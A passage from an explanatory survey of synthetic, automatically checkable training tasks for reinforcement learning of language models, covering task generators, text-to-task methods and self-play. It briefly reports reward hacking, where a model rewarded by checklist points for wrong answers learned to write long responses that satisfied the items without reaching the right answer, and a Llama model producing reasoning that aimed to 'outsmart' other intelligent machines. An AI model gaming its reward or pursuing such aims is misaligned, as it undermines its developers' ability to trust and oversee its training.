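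This generality makes the tasks slower to learn. In a second paper under the same short title, Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) explain that they ran no reinforcement learning because a run of a few thousand attempts would give little information about tasks this varied. A third paper, *REASONING CORE* (2026) by Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, expands the collection to 50 generators but tests it mainly by training models to copy reference answers. In those tests, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 41.7 on the reading test DROP when a fifth of its training text came from Reasoning Core, 39.2 when that fifth came from Reasoning Gym, and 33.1 with neither. On a set of algorithmic reasoning tasks, the scores were 45.3%, 40.7% and 43.6% respectively.

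The reinforcement learning evidence for Reasoning Core is a single pair of runs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. After 6,000 steps, the model trained on Reasoning Core scored 38.6% and the one trained on Reasoning Gym scored 23.1% on the same algorithmic tasks. But the Reasoning Gym model scored below the untrained model on a general knowledge test, which suggests that training had become unstable. Sileo and colleagues treat the gap only as an illustration. It is still unclear whether general generators are better than numerous ones for reinforcement learning.

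### RLVE: difficulty that moves with the model

Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards, raising the difficulty as it improved. Training began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever performance passed 70% over 20 steps. The model learned faster and finished with a higher score than one trained on all lengths from the start.

Zeng and colleagues applied the same idea to 400 environments, which they wrote by hand. Many came from programming contests, and others from mathematics, logic puzzles and classic algorithms. The model has to work out each answer without running code.

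Each environment has its own range of difficulty levels, which starts at level 0, and draws each new problem from a random level in the range. Once the model has made at least 128 attempts at the highest level (16 rollouts on each of eight problems), the program raises the top of the range by one level if at least 90% of those attempts were correct. The count then restarts, whether or not the range changed. The range covers at most four levels, so once it is full, adding a harder level removes the easiest one.

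Suppose an environment uses levels 3 to 6. If the model gets 116 of 128 attempts (90.6%) right at level 6, the range moves to levels 4 to 7. If it gets 115 right (89.8%), the range stays the same.

This rule raises difficulty cautiously. When the range is full, the model has already reached 90% on three of its four levels. At a pass rate of 0.95, 44% of groups of 16 are all correct and so give no training signal. The rule is also slow to raise difficulty when there are many environments. With 384 problems drawn per step, each of 400 environments receives about one, and only a quarter of those come from its top level, so collecting eight top-level problems takes about 30 steps.

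**Adaptive versus fixed difficulty.** Zeng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on sorting and on multiplication, once with the adaptive rule and once with each of three fixed difficulty ranges. With levels 0 to 1, the model soon solved everything and the training signal disappeared. With levels 0 to 100, some signal remained, but most problems were unsuitable and the model learned less. These two ranges are weak baselines because, by the sorting environment's formula, level 1 is a list of about three numbers and level 100 is a list of about 41,000, far too long for the model's response limit.

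The fairer comparison is between the adaptive run and the fixed setting of levels 0 to 20, which for sorting means lists of about 3 to 20 numbers. This fixed setting had an advantage because the tests used the same range. The adaptive run still did as well or better, without anyone having to choose the range beforehand.

Choosing difficulty ranges by hand becomes impractical with many environments. In joint training on 256 environments, the highest level reached by step 400 varied from 0 to 12 across environments. Using a fixed range of 0 to 20 for every environment gave worse results with each of four models. However, many levels in that range were too hard for the models, so the experiment does not rule out a fixed range tuned to each environment.

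Zhu, Liu and colleagues found the opposite on their logic tasks, where a uniform mixture of difficulties did better than a staged curriculum with the same budget. The two results may be compatible. If most tasks in a mixture are already within the model's reach, changing their order prevents few wasted rollouts, whereas a generator with no upper limit on difficulty can easily produce impossible tasks.

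**Adding environments.** The same four models also trained on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. The smallest set contained only multiplication, and each larger set included the smaller ones. Each increase improved results on a test of 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. Since even one environment can produce unlimited problems, the larger sets helped by adding new kinds of problem.

Some of the test environments closely resemble training environments, though. The test set and the 256 training environments include different versions of the Skyscraper puzzle and the number game Countdown. Part of the improvement may therefore come from practice on similar tasks, which makes results on outside benchmarks more informative.

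Zeng and colleagues started from ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original training problems. They trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and its average score over six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 hours instead raised the average by only 0.49 points.

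The comparison is between fresh problems and a set the model had largely exhausted, so almost any suitable new data might have beaten the old set. It also does not separate the effect of the new environments from that of adaptive difficulty.

A second experiment gives a better test of the data. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning and trained it either on their environments or on DeepMath-103K, a set of 103,000 mathematics problems. With the same training setup, training on the environments raised the average score by about 2 points more. The two trained models scored similarly on AIME, but the one trained on the environments did better on programming and logic, which DeepMath-103K does not cover.

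DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. Zeng and colleagues say their collection is far cheaper, but they do not give the cost of the expert labour used to write its 400 environments by hand.

### ReSyn: generators written by a model

Zeng and colleagues tried to use language models to write their environments, but they could not maintain quality without human help. The prompts were ambiguous, the generators were unreliable, and the verifiers were prone to mishandling unexpected answers. The models also had trouble designing problems that were much easier to check than to solve.

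ReSyn, by He and colleagues, used this approach and relied on heavy filtering. For each topic keyword, such as "graph coloring" or "time scheduling", Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight environments in Python. One of them generates a square grid of numbers from 1 to 9 and asks for the smallest sum along a path from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The number of cells on each side of the grid is the difficulty level plus 2. In one 4×4 example, the smallest sum is 24. The verifier computes this sum with a standard algorithm and compares it with the model's answer.

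The same Claude model then judged the code. An environment had to meet at least one of two conditions: its verifier works without a stored answer, or code can solve the problem efficiently while a person would struggle to do it by hand. The grid puzzle meets the second condition, since its verifier solves the problem. The model also checked sample questions at each difficulty level for missing information and loopholes. An environment that failed went back for revision and was discarded if it failed again.

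He and colleagues used a final filter to test the difficulty setting. Claude attempted problems at five levels, and they kept an environment only if Claude's success rate fell significantly as the level rose. This removed environments that were always easy or always impossible. Of about 800 environments, 418 passed and supplied 16,000 training problems.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these problems for 400 steps. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9% to 75.2%. Its GSM8K score rose from 82.3% to 91.4% and its AIME 2024 score from 9.8% to 14.0%, although the training set contained no problems written for those tests.

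The gain on BIG-Bench Hard should be discounted somewhat. When the prompt included three worked examples, training raised the score by only 2.8 points, from 70.4% to 73.2%. He and colleagues had also drawn some of their keywords by showing a model one problem from each of the benchmark's tasks, so the training topics were not independent of the test. On a harder successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the score rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, a relative gain of 27%, but always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%.

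One experiment compared three sources of reward. In the first, the generated verifier scored each answer. In the second, generated code computed a reference answer, and answers that matched it earned a reward. In the third, the language model worked out the reference answer in words.

| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | BIG-Bench Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
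| Verifier written as code | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Reference answer computed by code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Reference answer written by the model | 68.8% | 14.3% |

He and colleagues argue that a model can specify how to check problems that it cannot solve. But verifiers beat code-computed answers by only 0.3 points on the first benchmark. Most of the gain on that benchmark came from using code instead of the model's own reasoning, and the three methods were almost equal on the harder benchmark. Verifiers did produce the fastest learning on ReSyn's own validation problems.

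*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used models to write and refine pairs of generators and validators. Two rounds expanded 400 starting families of logic puzzles to 953. Training on the newer material gave better results than training on the original families for the same number of steps, including a score 3 points higher on AIME 2025. Models can therefore do much of the work of writing environments, although people still have to set up the process and choose the filters.

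### Bugs, repetition and puzzles

An answer that a program computes can still be wrong. Sileo and colleagues used language models to help search two other libraries for faults, and confirmed each suspected fault by hand. They found serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine generators from SynLogic, a collection of logic games. One Reasoning Gym task asks whether a pattern in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, will stop changing. Its scorer converts the answer's text to a truth value, but Python treats any non-empty text as true, even the word "False", so every non-empty answer receives full credit.

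In SynLogic's version of Futoshiki, a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between cells, the generator picked each sign at random without checking the solution. With the usual four signs, only 1 in 16 stored solutions satisfies the signs in its puzzle. Sileo and colleagues had corrected their own generators during development, so the audit can't be used to rank the libraries, but it shows that widely used generators need testing. ReSyn has a similar weakness, because its verifiers can accept wrong answers even though they rarely crash after filtering.

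A generator can also produce endless problems that all need the same method. In *Gym-V* (2026), which uses puzzles presented as images, many geometry tasks amounted to estimating one quantity from a picture. Training on those tasks transferred less well than training on more varied puzzles, and it slightly lowered scores on algorithmic tasks. He and colleagues held the total at about 16,000 problems and found that training on 400 environments gave 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, 100 gave 69.9% and 25 gave 71.2%. Using 400 environments was clearly best, but 25 did better than 100, which suggests that the choice of environments matters as well as the number.

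Combining existing environments can add variety. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) feeds the output of one environment into another, so the model might have to sort a list and then use the result in a second problem. 400 environments give up to 160,000 ordered pairs, though many outputs will not fit the next input. The combined tasks require longer reasoning, but they still draw on the same 400 ideas.

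Subject matter is the hardest limit to remove. Generators have spread beyond text, and *TRON* (2026) provides 520 environments that generate images and questions about them, but each environment still needs rules that can be fully specified in code. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that generators are poorly suited to subjects that require broad knowledge or creativity, or whose answers have no fixed structure. Whether training on artificial rules improves a model's performance in those subjects is a separate empirical question. A program also cannot invent the facts of medicine or law, so a developer has to take them from existing text.

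## Turning existing text and problems into checkable tasks

Textbooks, forum threads and case reports are full of facts and arguments, but few come with an answer that a program can check. Four methods supply one. Golden Goose hides a passage of a text, and Knowledge-to-Verification hides a single name. Synthetic Data RL has a model write questions and vote on the answers, while Combinatorial Synthesis produces new programming problems with tests. Whole codebases can also supply tasks, but those tasks need an environment for an agent to work in. The four methods differ mainly in where the reference answer comes from, which matters because a mistake in that answer leads to a wrong reward.

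### Golden Goose: hiding a passage

Lu and colleagues start from a text that contains some reasoning, such as a textbook question with its worked solution. OpenAI's GPT-5 turns it into a task:

1. It chooses several consecutive steps that matter to the argument and replaces them with a gap.
2. It keeps the removed steps as the right answer.
3. It writes at least ten wrong alternatives, called *distractors*, in a similar style and of similar length.

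The policy then sees the text with its gap and a shuffled list of options, and the verifier checks which one it picked. A made-up task with four options might look like this:

> **Question:** Why does salt melt ice?
>
> **Solution:** At 0 °C, water molecules leave the ice and rejoin it at the same rate. \_\_\_\_\_ The ice therefore shrinks until the temperature falls to a lower freezing point.
>
> A. Dissolving salt gives off heat, so molecules leave the ice faster.
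> B. Dissolved salt slows the rate at which molecules rejoin the ice, but not the rate at which they leave.
> C. Dissolved salt slows the rate at which molecules leave the ice, but not the rate at which they rejoin.
> D. Dissolved salt speeds up both rates equally.

The correct option is B. Options C and D contradict the sentence after the gap, so a model can rule them out without any information about how salt works. Guessing between A and B then gives the correct answer half the time.

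The full dataset has more than 700,000 tasks, drawn from a mathematics forum, a collection of programming problems without tests, and nearly 12,000 university textbooks. The original passages are not always correct. Forum solutions are sometimes incomplete, and a model wrote the programming solutions. A distractor can also be correct. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the missing line of C reserves memory for five integers. One distractor reserves space for five pointers, which is more than enough on ordinary computers, so the program would still run, but a model that chose it would score 0.

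Lu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving for another 1,100 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, with these changes in benchmark scores:

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks only | +0.63 | +0.95 | +0.13 |
| Old tasks and Golden Goose | +2.71 | +2.12 | +3.48 |

The gain was largest in science, where the old set had the fewest tasks. With similar compute, Zeng and colleagues' hand-written puzzle environments had added only 0.62 points there. Most of the benchmarks are not multiple-choice, so practice with that format can't explain the whole gain.

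The 4-billion-parameter model had also levelled off. On graduate-level science questions, one of several tests, further training on the old tasks lowered its score from 64.4% to 62.9%, while adding the new tasks raised it to 66.8%. The run with the new tasks was longer (270 extra steps against 156), but the other run was getting worse, so more steps would probably not have helped it.

**Cybersecurity.** This field had no open RLVR data, so Lu and colleagues made 180,000 tasks from web pages. Because the pages were messy, GPT-5 first extracted or summarised a useful passage, so the hidden text may be GPT-5's paraphrase. They then removed tasks that the model to be trained solved in all 16 attempts. After 100 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 79.0% on three security benchmarks, up from 74.6%. Most of the gain came from a multiple-choice test on threat intelligence, where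 the score rose by 10.4 points, while the other two scores rose by 2.3 and 0.7. Without a comparison run on unrelated multiple-choice questions, it is hard to say how much of the gain reflects knowledge of security.

### When a guess earns the reward

A model that guesses at random on a four-option question passes 25% of the time. In a group of eight rollouts, it passes twice on average, and all eight fail in only 10% of groups (0.75⁸). When exactly two pass, GRPO gives each lucky rollout an advantage of +1.73, the same as each of the two correct rollouts in the prime-number example.

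| Options | Chance of a lucky pass | Average passes in eight | Groups that produce an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 2 | 90% |
| 9 | 11% | 0.9 | 61% |

Updates from lucky guesses favour no particular line of reasoning, so over many questions they mostly add noise, which can be large. If a model solves a multiple-choice question in 10% of its attempts and guesses at random in the rest, it passes 32.5% of the time with four options, and 69% of those passes are guesses. With nine options, it passes 20% of the time, and half of those passes are guesses. Where reasoning does not improve accuracy, guessing gets the same average reward in fewer words.

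Lucky passes also mislead difficulty filters. A model guessing at random on a four-option question passes two to four of eight attempts 61% of the time, so a question entirely beyond it can look suitably difficult. The same problem affects Lu and colleagues' finding that about 70% of their new tasks gave both successes and failures in 16 attempts, since random guessing among nine options would do so on 85% of tasks. The benchmark gains are therefore better evidence that the data is useful.

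Lu and colleagues also tried removing the answer options, asking the model to write the missing passage of a mathematics solution and having another model judge it. The model failed every attempt on more than 83% of tasks, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the problem from the beginning. With three options, most tasks were too easy because the model could find flaws in the wrong ones.

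Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, separate random picks from elimination. They write the chance that a rollout with flawed reasoning still picks the right option as

$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing, and $s$ is the chance that flawed reasoning leads to the right option anyway. Adding options reduces the second term, and making the distractors more tempting reduces the first. In a sample that a model judged and people then checked, 24% of responses to two-option questions were right for the wrong reasons, compared with 9.5% of responses to ten-option questions.

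Obviously wrong distractors hurt training the most. Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two-option questions and tested it on ten-option questions. The model scored 39.9% when trained with the distractors it was least likely to choose, 46.7% with random distractors, and 47.0% with the ones it was most likely to choose. Training on all ten options gave 50.1%, though part of that advantage comes from matching the test format.

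They then replaced weak distractors in a set of medical questions one at a time. The model averaged 42.6% over five medical benchmarks after training on the revised questions, compared with 40.9% with the original options and 40.8% with the options removed. But the distractor that best fools a model may be a correct answer. For 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator proposed at least one distractor that meant the same as the answer, such as "thiamine" for vitamin B1, which a separate check had to remove. Style might also reveal which options are distractors, although *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found no measurable rise in reliance on such clues after training.

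### Knowledge-to-Verification: hiding a name

A model is much less likely to guess correctly when it has to supply a name without seeing any options. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such questions from raw text in agriculture, law and medicine, using 20 to 40 megabytes for each field. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model builds a *knowledge graph* by listing the things that the text names, such as genes or legal terms, and the relations between them. A program then picks a chain of three linked names and hides one, and the Qwen model writes up the chain as a paragraph with a blank. The hidden name is the reference answer, and a simple rule compares the policy's answer with it.

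One resulting question describes a nerve disease and leaves out the gene responsible, TRPV4. The answer is too easy to guess because it abbreviates the full name of the protein that the gene encodes, "transient receptor potential cation channel, subfamily V, member 4", which appears in the question's text.

Yuan and colleagues also reward the reasoning. The 72-billion-parameter model writes a checklist for each question, with items such as placing the gene on the correct chromosome, and a smaller model marks each item yes or no. A correct answer earns 6 points plus the share of items passed, and a wrong one earns nothing from the checklist. The right format earns up to 0.75 points.

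Two doctoral students checked a sample of the graph against its source texts and found 97% of the names and 95.5% of the relations consistent. Each question uses three names and two relations, so if errors are independent, about 83% of questions contain only correct names and relations. An automated check rated only 73% of names and 81% of relations correct. The filter used during training drops only silent groups, so it does not identify false facts. The name-matching rule could also reject a correct synonym.

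Training still helped in all three subjects. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 63.1% to 69.2% in agriculture, from 54.1% to 57.0% in law and from 67.2% to 69.1% in medicine.

### Synthetic Data RL: starting from a description

*Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) requires only a description of the task and its input and output formats from the user. GPT-4o derives keywords from the description, and a search with those keywords finds related passages in a library such as Wikipedia. GPT-4o then writes 500 questions based on the passages and answers each one several times. The most common answer becomes the reference answer.

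The model to be trained attempts every question. GPT-4o then writes harder versions of the questions that model solves and easier versions of those it misses. Repeated attempts then give each question a pass rate, and the 500 questions with the lowest rates above zero become the training set.

Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these 500 synthetic questions raised its GSM8K score from 62.5% to 91.7%. Training on 500 human-written questions gave 91.2%, and training on all 7,473 gave 92.1%. The starting model had no instruction training, and Alibaba's instruction-trained version scores 88.8%, so much of the 29-point gain may come from learning how to present an answer. On MedQA, a medical exam, the synthetic questions raised the score from 53.0% to 61.9%, while 500 human-written ones raised it to 64.4%.

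Voting removes GPT-4o's occasional errors but not its consistent ones. The selection rule may even favour consistent errors, since questions with wrong answer keys tend to have low pass rates. On four-option questions, a pass rate well below 25% means that the model tends to choose another option, which is sometimes the correct one. Even so, the selected questions gave scores 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than the full synthetic set on the four tests compared.

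Yuan and colleagues ran this method on their own texts, using the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of GPT-4o. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the results and compared it with several versions of their own method.

| Training | Agriculture (SeedBench) | Law (LawBench) | Medicine (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Data RL | 59.1% | 37.9% | 73.7% |
| Knowledge-to-Verification, no checklist | 61.6% | 38.0% | 75.9% |
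| The same, with checklist | 62.8% | 43.3% | 78.5% |
| The same, with checklist points even for wrong answers | 53.4% | 35.1% | 72.2% |

The hidden-name questions accounted for about two-thirds of the advantage in agriculture, a little under half in medicine and almost none in law, and the checklist accounted for the rest. Awarding checklist points for wrong answers was worse than having no checklist, because the model learned to write long responses that satisfied the items without reaching the right answer.

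### Combinatorial Synthesis: new programming problems from old ones

*Combinatorial Synthesis* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts with 1,710 contest problems of at least medium difficulty. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 breaks each problem into four parts: the central algorithmic idea, the story, possible solution strategies and the difficulty. The model then receives one story, along with three existing sets of parts as examples, and writes a new set. "Recombination" describes this step only loosely, because the prompt tells the model not to reuse or merge the ideas in the examples.

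In one original problem, the solver compares a short binary string with every stretch of the same length in a longer one and counts the total mismatches. In the new problem, a machine inspects a roll of cloth, and the solver must find the highest defect score in each stretch of the roll. The best solution to the new problem needs a different data structure.

DeepSeek-V3.2 next writes the problem, a solution and a program that generates tests. A task is discarded unless the solution passes every test. Eight attempts per seed problem gave about 13,700 candidates, and Zheng and colleagues kept 5,000 of them. To strengthen the tests, the model also writes *near-miss* solutions, which contain subtle faults, and revises the test generator to catch them. This raised the average number of tests per task from 15 to 35. In *Powering Verifiable Learning via Automated Evolutionary Data Synthesis*, Du,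 Li and colleagues (2026) also identify weak checks as a main obstacle, and they generate problems, candidate solutions and checks together.

The same model writes the solution and the tests, so it can make the same mistake in both. Zheng and colleagues measured this on 300 real contest problems with known tests. The model's solution agreed with its own tests on 160 problems, and 145 of those solutions passed the real tests, so about one in eleven was wrong despite the agreement. Near-miss solutions may expose some of these errors, but the procedure assumes the reference solution is correct, so it can also reinforce a mistake in the tests.

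A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model averaged 18.2% on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems before training. Training on 5,000 of the new synthetic tasks raised its average to 25.8%, compared with 23.2% for the same number of either real contest problems or tasks from KodCode, an earlier synthetic collection. Some of the advantage may come from difficulty, because the real problems were a random sample, while the new tasks grew out of medium and harder seeds.

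### Choosing a source for the answer

| Method | Material needed | Reference answer | What can go wrong | Chance of a lucky pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Goose | Text that contains reasoning | The hidden passage | Error in the text; a distractor that is also right | 11% with nine options |
| Knowledge-to-Verification | Specialist text | The hidden name | Extraction error; rejected synonym; answer given away | Very low |
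| Synthetic Data RL | Task description and a searchable library | The model's most common answer | The same mistake in most votes | Up to 50%, for yes/no questions |
| Combinatorial Synthesis | Existing programming problems | Tests that agree with the model's solution | The same mistake in both | Very low |

The generating model does not always have to be large. Knowledge-to-Verification lost less than 2 points on each of three specialist tests when a 7-billion-parameter model generated all the text. Synthetic Data RL lost about 2 points on both GSM8K and MedQA with a teacher of that size.

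A developer should therefore choose a method mainly by how much the generating model can be trusted in the subject. If the model often gives wrong answers, hiding part of a reliable text is safer because the model does not have to work out the answer. Voting is better suited to subjects where the model is usually right. Generated tests are better suited to problems that have some independent solutions or tests with which to measure the error rate.

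## Training a model to set its own problems

Golden Goose and the other text-based methods need source material, a strong generating model or both. Self-play tries to do without either. One model, the *proposer*, writes tasks for another, the *solver*, and the two are often a single network with two different prompts. A typical round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a candidate task, often after seeing a few earlier ones.
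2. A check discards broken tasks and settles the right answer.
3. The solver attempts each surviving task several times, which gives an estimate of its pass rate.
4. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for useful tasks.

A verifier can check whether an answer is right but not whether the task was worth attempting, so the proposer's reward largely determines what the solver practises. That reward therefore needs a formula for how useful a task is. If every valid task earned the same reward, the proposer could keep writing trivial sums, and if it were rewarded whenever the solver failed, it would learn to write impossible tasks.

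### Absolute Zero: tasks made from running code

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built the loop around Python. Each task starts from a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to supply one of the three. For example, the program might add up the squares of the even numbers in a list, so the input [1, 2, 4] gives 20.

- In a *deduction* task, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output, 20.
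- In an *abduction* task, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input. The check runs the program on the solver's answer, so [4, 2] is also correct.
- In an *induction* task, it sees a short description and half of the input–output pairs, and writes a program. The other pairs serve as hidden tests.

Python runs the proposed program to produce the output, so the proposer does not supply it. The task is kept if the program returns something without an error, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output on a second run. Two runs are a weak test for randomness, since a program that returns the result of a coin flip passes half the time. The descriptions in induction tasks are not checked, so they can mislead the solver even though the outputs are right.

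The solver then attempts the task several times. If $\bar{s}$ is the share of correct attempts, the proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{s} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{s} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{s} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and a proposal that fails the checks gets −1. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875, four earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives most to the hardest task that the solver manages at least once. Chance softens the effect. A task with a true pass rate of 0.02 usually produces eight failures and no reward, so on average it earns only 0.13. For a true pass rate $p$, the average is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which is highest, at 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26.

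Both roles share one set of weights, and each update uses 64 examples from all six combinations of role and task type. The advantage formula is GRPO's, but it compares all the examples in a combination instead of attempts at one task, so a correct answer to an easy task can still have a positive advantage.

Training starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged. The untrained model uses it to write an initial set of tasks, and the loop needs no other training data. Each score below is an average of results on coding and mathematics benchmarks.

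| Starting model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best rival trained on human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero's headline result is a combined score of 50.4 on coding and mathematics, against 48.6 for the best rival of the same size. But those two models started from different versions of Qwen. When the starting model was the same, self-play scored clearly higher than the rivals with the coding version and lower with the other two. Most of the rivals also trained on only one of the two subjects. On mathematics alone, the best rival scored 45.8, against 39.1 for the stronger Absolute Zero model.

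The score of 39.1 was still 15.2 points higher than before training, which used only code tasks. Some of the gain may reflect better presentation of answers, since Alibaba's instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B already scores 37.0. Larger models gained more, with overall scores rising by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues also report that the Llama model occasionally produced alarming reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines", and conclude that self-play still needs human oversight.

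### R-Zero and what a vote cannot check

Most mathematics problems stated in words don't come with a program that computes the answer. R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) has the solver attempt each problem several times and uses the most common answer as the label. The proposer and solver are separate models, and a penalty discourages repeated problems. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) explains that R-Zero keeps only problems whose solve rate falls within a fixed band, so the solver has to attempt every candidate several times, including those that are rejected.

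Without an executor, the label comes from a majority vote among the solver's attempts, so the solver's mistakes can make it wrong. Suppose five of the eight attempts in the prime-number example answer 78 and the other three give the correct 77. The label is then 78, and GRPO gives each wrong rollout an advantage of +0.77 and each correct one −1.29. The apparent pass rate is 62.5%, so a difficulty filter would probably keep the problem. It is also hard to tell a difficult problem from one with missing information by voting, because both produce scattered answers.

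Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) measured this drawback in *OpenSIR*. Their method also takes its labels from a vote, and they varied how much the solver's answers had to agree for a problem to earn credit for difficulty. For 300 problems from each run, they compared the label with GPT-5's most common answer. Before training, their model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged 25.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks.

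| Lowest agreement accepted | Labels matching GPT-5's answer | Mathematics average after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70.8% | 29.6% |
| 0.3 | 52.3% | 27.8% |
| 0.1 | 42.3% | 26.0% |

GPT-5 can also be wrong, but the trend is steep. With the loosest limit, wrong labels cancelled almost all the benefit of training. A developer who relies on voting therefore has to discard most problems that the solver rarely gets right. When a program computes the answer, the label is as reliable for a task solved once in eight attempts as for an easy one.

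*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with agents. Its proposer first carries out a task in a simulated world and records the final state, which becomes the reference. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 85.1%, against 24.3% with an R-Zero-style vote on the final state. Much of that gap comes from other differences, such as the method's reward for partly completed tasks. Without that reward, and on a different set of ALFWorld tasks, recorded states gave 65.7% and a vote gave 59.3%. Those two versions also differed in how the proposer wrote its tasks.

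### Rewarding the proposer for difficulty

The cheapest family of proposer rewards uses only the solver's pass rate, and the formula can favour quite different tasks. OpenSIR gives the most credit when 70% of the solver's answers agree, and none below 50% or above 90%. Within that range, with $G$ attempts and an agreement rate of $s$, the score is

$$1 - \eta\,|s - 0.7|, \qquad \eta = \frac{1 - 1/G}{0.2}$$

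With eight attempts, $\eta$ is 4.375, which gives these scores:

| Attempts that match the label | Absolute Zero | OpenSIR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.23 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

OpenSIR's preference for easier tasks makes sense because its labels come from a vote. If only one answer in eight matches the label, the problem is probably broken when the label came from a vote, but hard and worth training on when the label came from Python.

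Pass rate doesn't measure variety, so a proposer could earn the maximum score with endless versions of one problem. OpenSIR adds a diversity score based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The score is one minus the similarity between a new problem and the most similar of all earlier ones, so a similarity of 0.95 earns 0.05 and a similarity of 0.6 earns 0.4. A smaller term rewards problems that need longer solutions.

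The 3-billion-parameter model started from the problem "What is 1+1?" and eventually covered 5,914 mathematical concepts, compared with 3,328 without the diversity score. Removing that score lowered the mathematics average from 29.6% to 26.8%, erasing more than two-thirds of the gain from training. Kwan and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero and R-Zero on four models that had already been trained extensively after pretraining. The table gives averages over the seven mathematics benchmarks, and the human-data column shows the better of two runs, each on about 7,500 problems.

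| Model | Before | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Human data | OpenSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.6% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 28.3% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.9% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 31.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 50.7% | 51.4% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 71.8% | 71.1% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

OpenSIR consistently outperforms the competing methods, though its developers ran those methods themselves. The weak results for Absolute Zero and R-Zero suggest that their larger gains depend partly on starting from a model with little previous training.

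### Rewarding measured improvement

Two tasks with the same pass rate can exercise different skills. A more direct reward would train the solver on the proposed tasks and measure whether it gets better at real ones. SOAR, which Sundaram and colleagues introduced in 2026, does this with a copy of the solver. It trains the copy on a group of proposed problems $X_k$, tests it on a set $Q_R$ of hard reference problems and then discards it. The reward is

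$$R(X_k) = \mathrm{Acc}(\theta'_k, Q_R) - \mathrm{Acc}(\theta, Q_R)$$

where $\theta$ is the solver before this training and $\theta'_k$ is the copy after it. If the solver gets 5 of 92 reference problems right beforehand and the copies average 9, the reward is 4/92, or about 0.04. Every problem in the group receives this value, including any that taught nothing. Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, point out that when the reference problems are very hard, the reward is often zero or mostly noise.

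The method also takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a reimplementation in which each step used four groups of 64 problems and trained a copy of the model on each group four times. Each step therefore required 16 short training runs and 17 tests on the reference set, and produced at most four distinct reward values. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours.

### Rewarding agreement between gradients

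*CompassPlay* estimates the improvement without training a copy of the model. It uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect its error. Let $g$ be the gradient for a proposed task with a correct solution, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the average gradient for a set of reference problems. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the task lowers the error on the reference problems by about $\eta\,\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the task should also help with the reference problems.

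The inner product also grows with the length of $g$, so CompassPlay divides by both lengths and uses the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r = \frac{\langle g, g_{\text{ref}}\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

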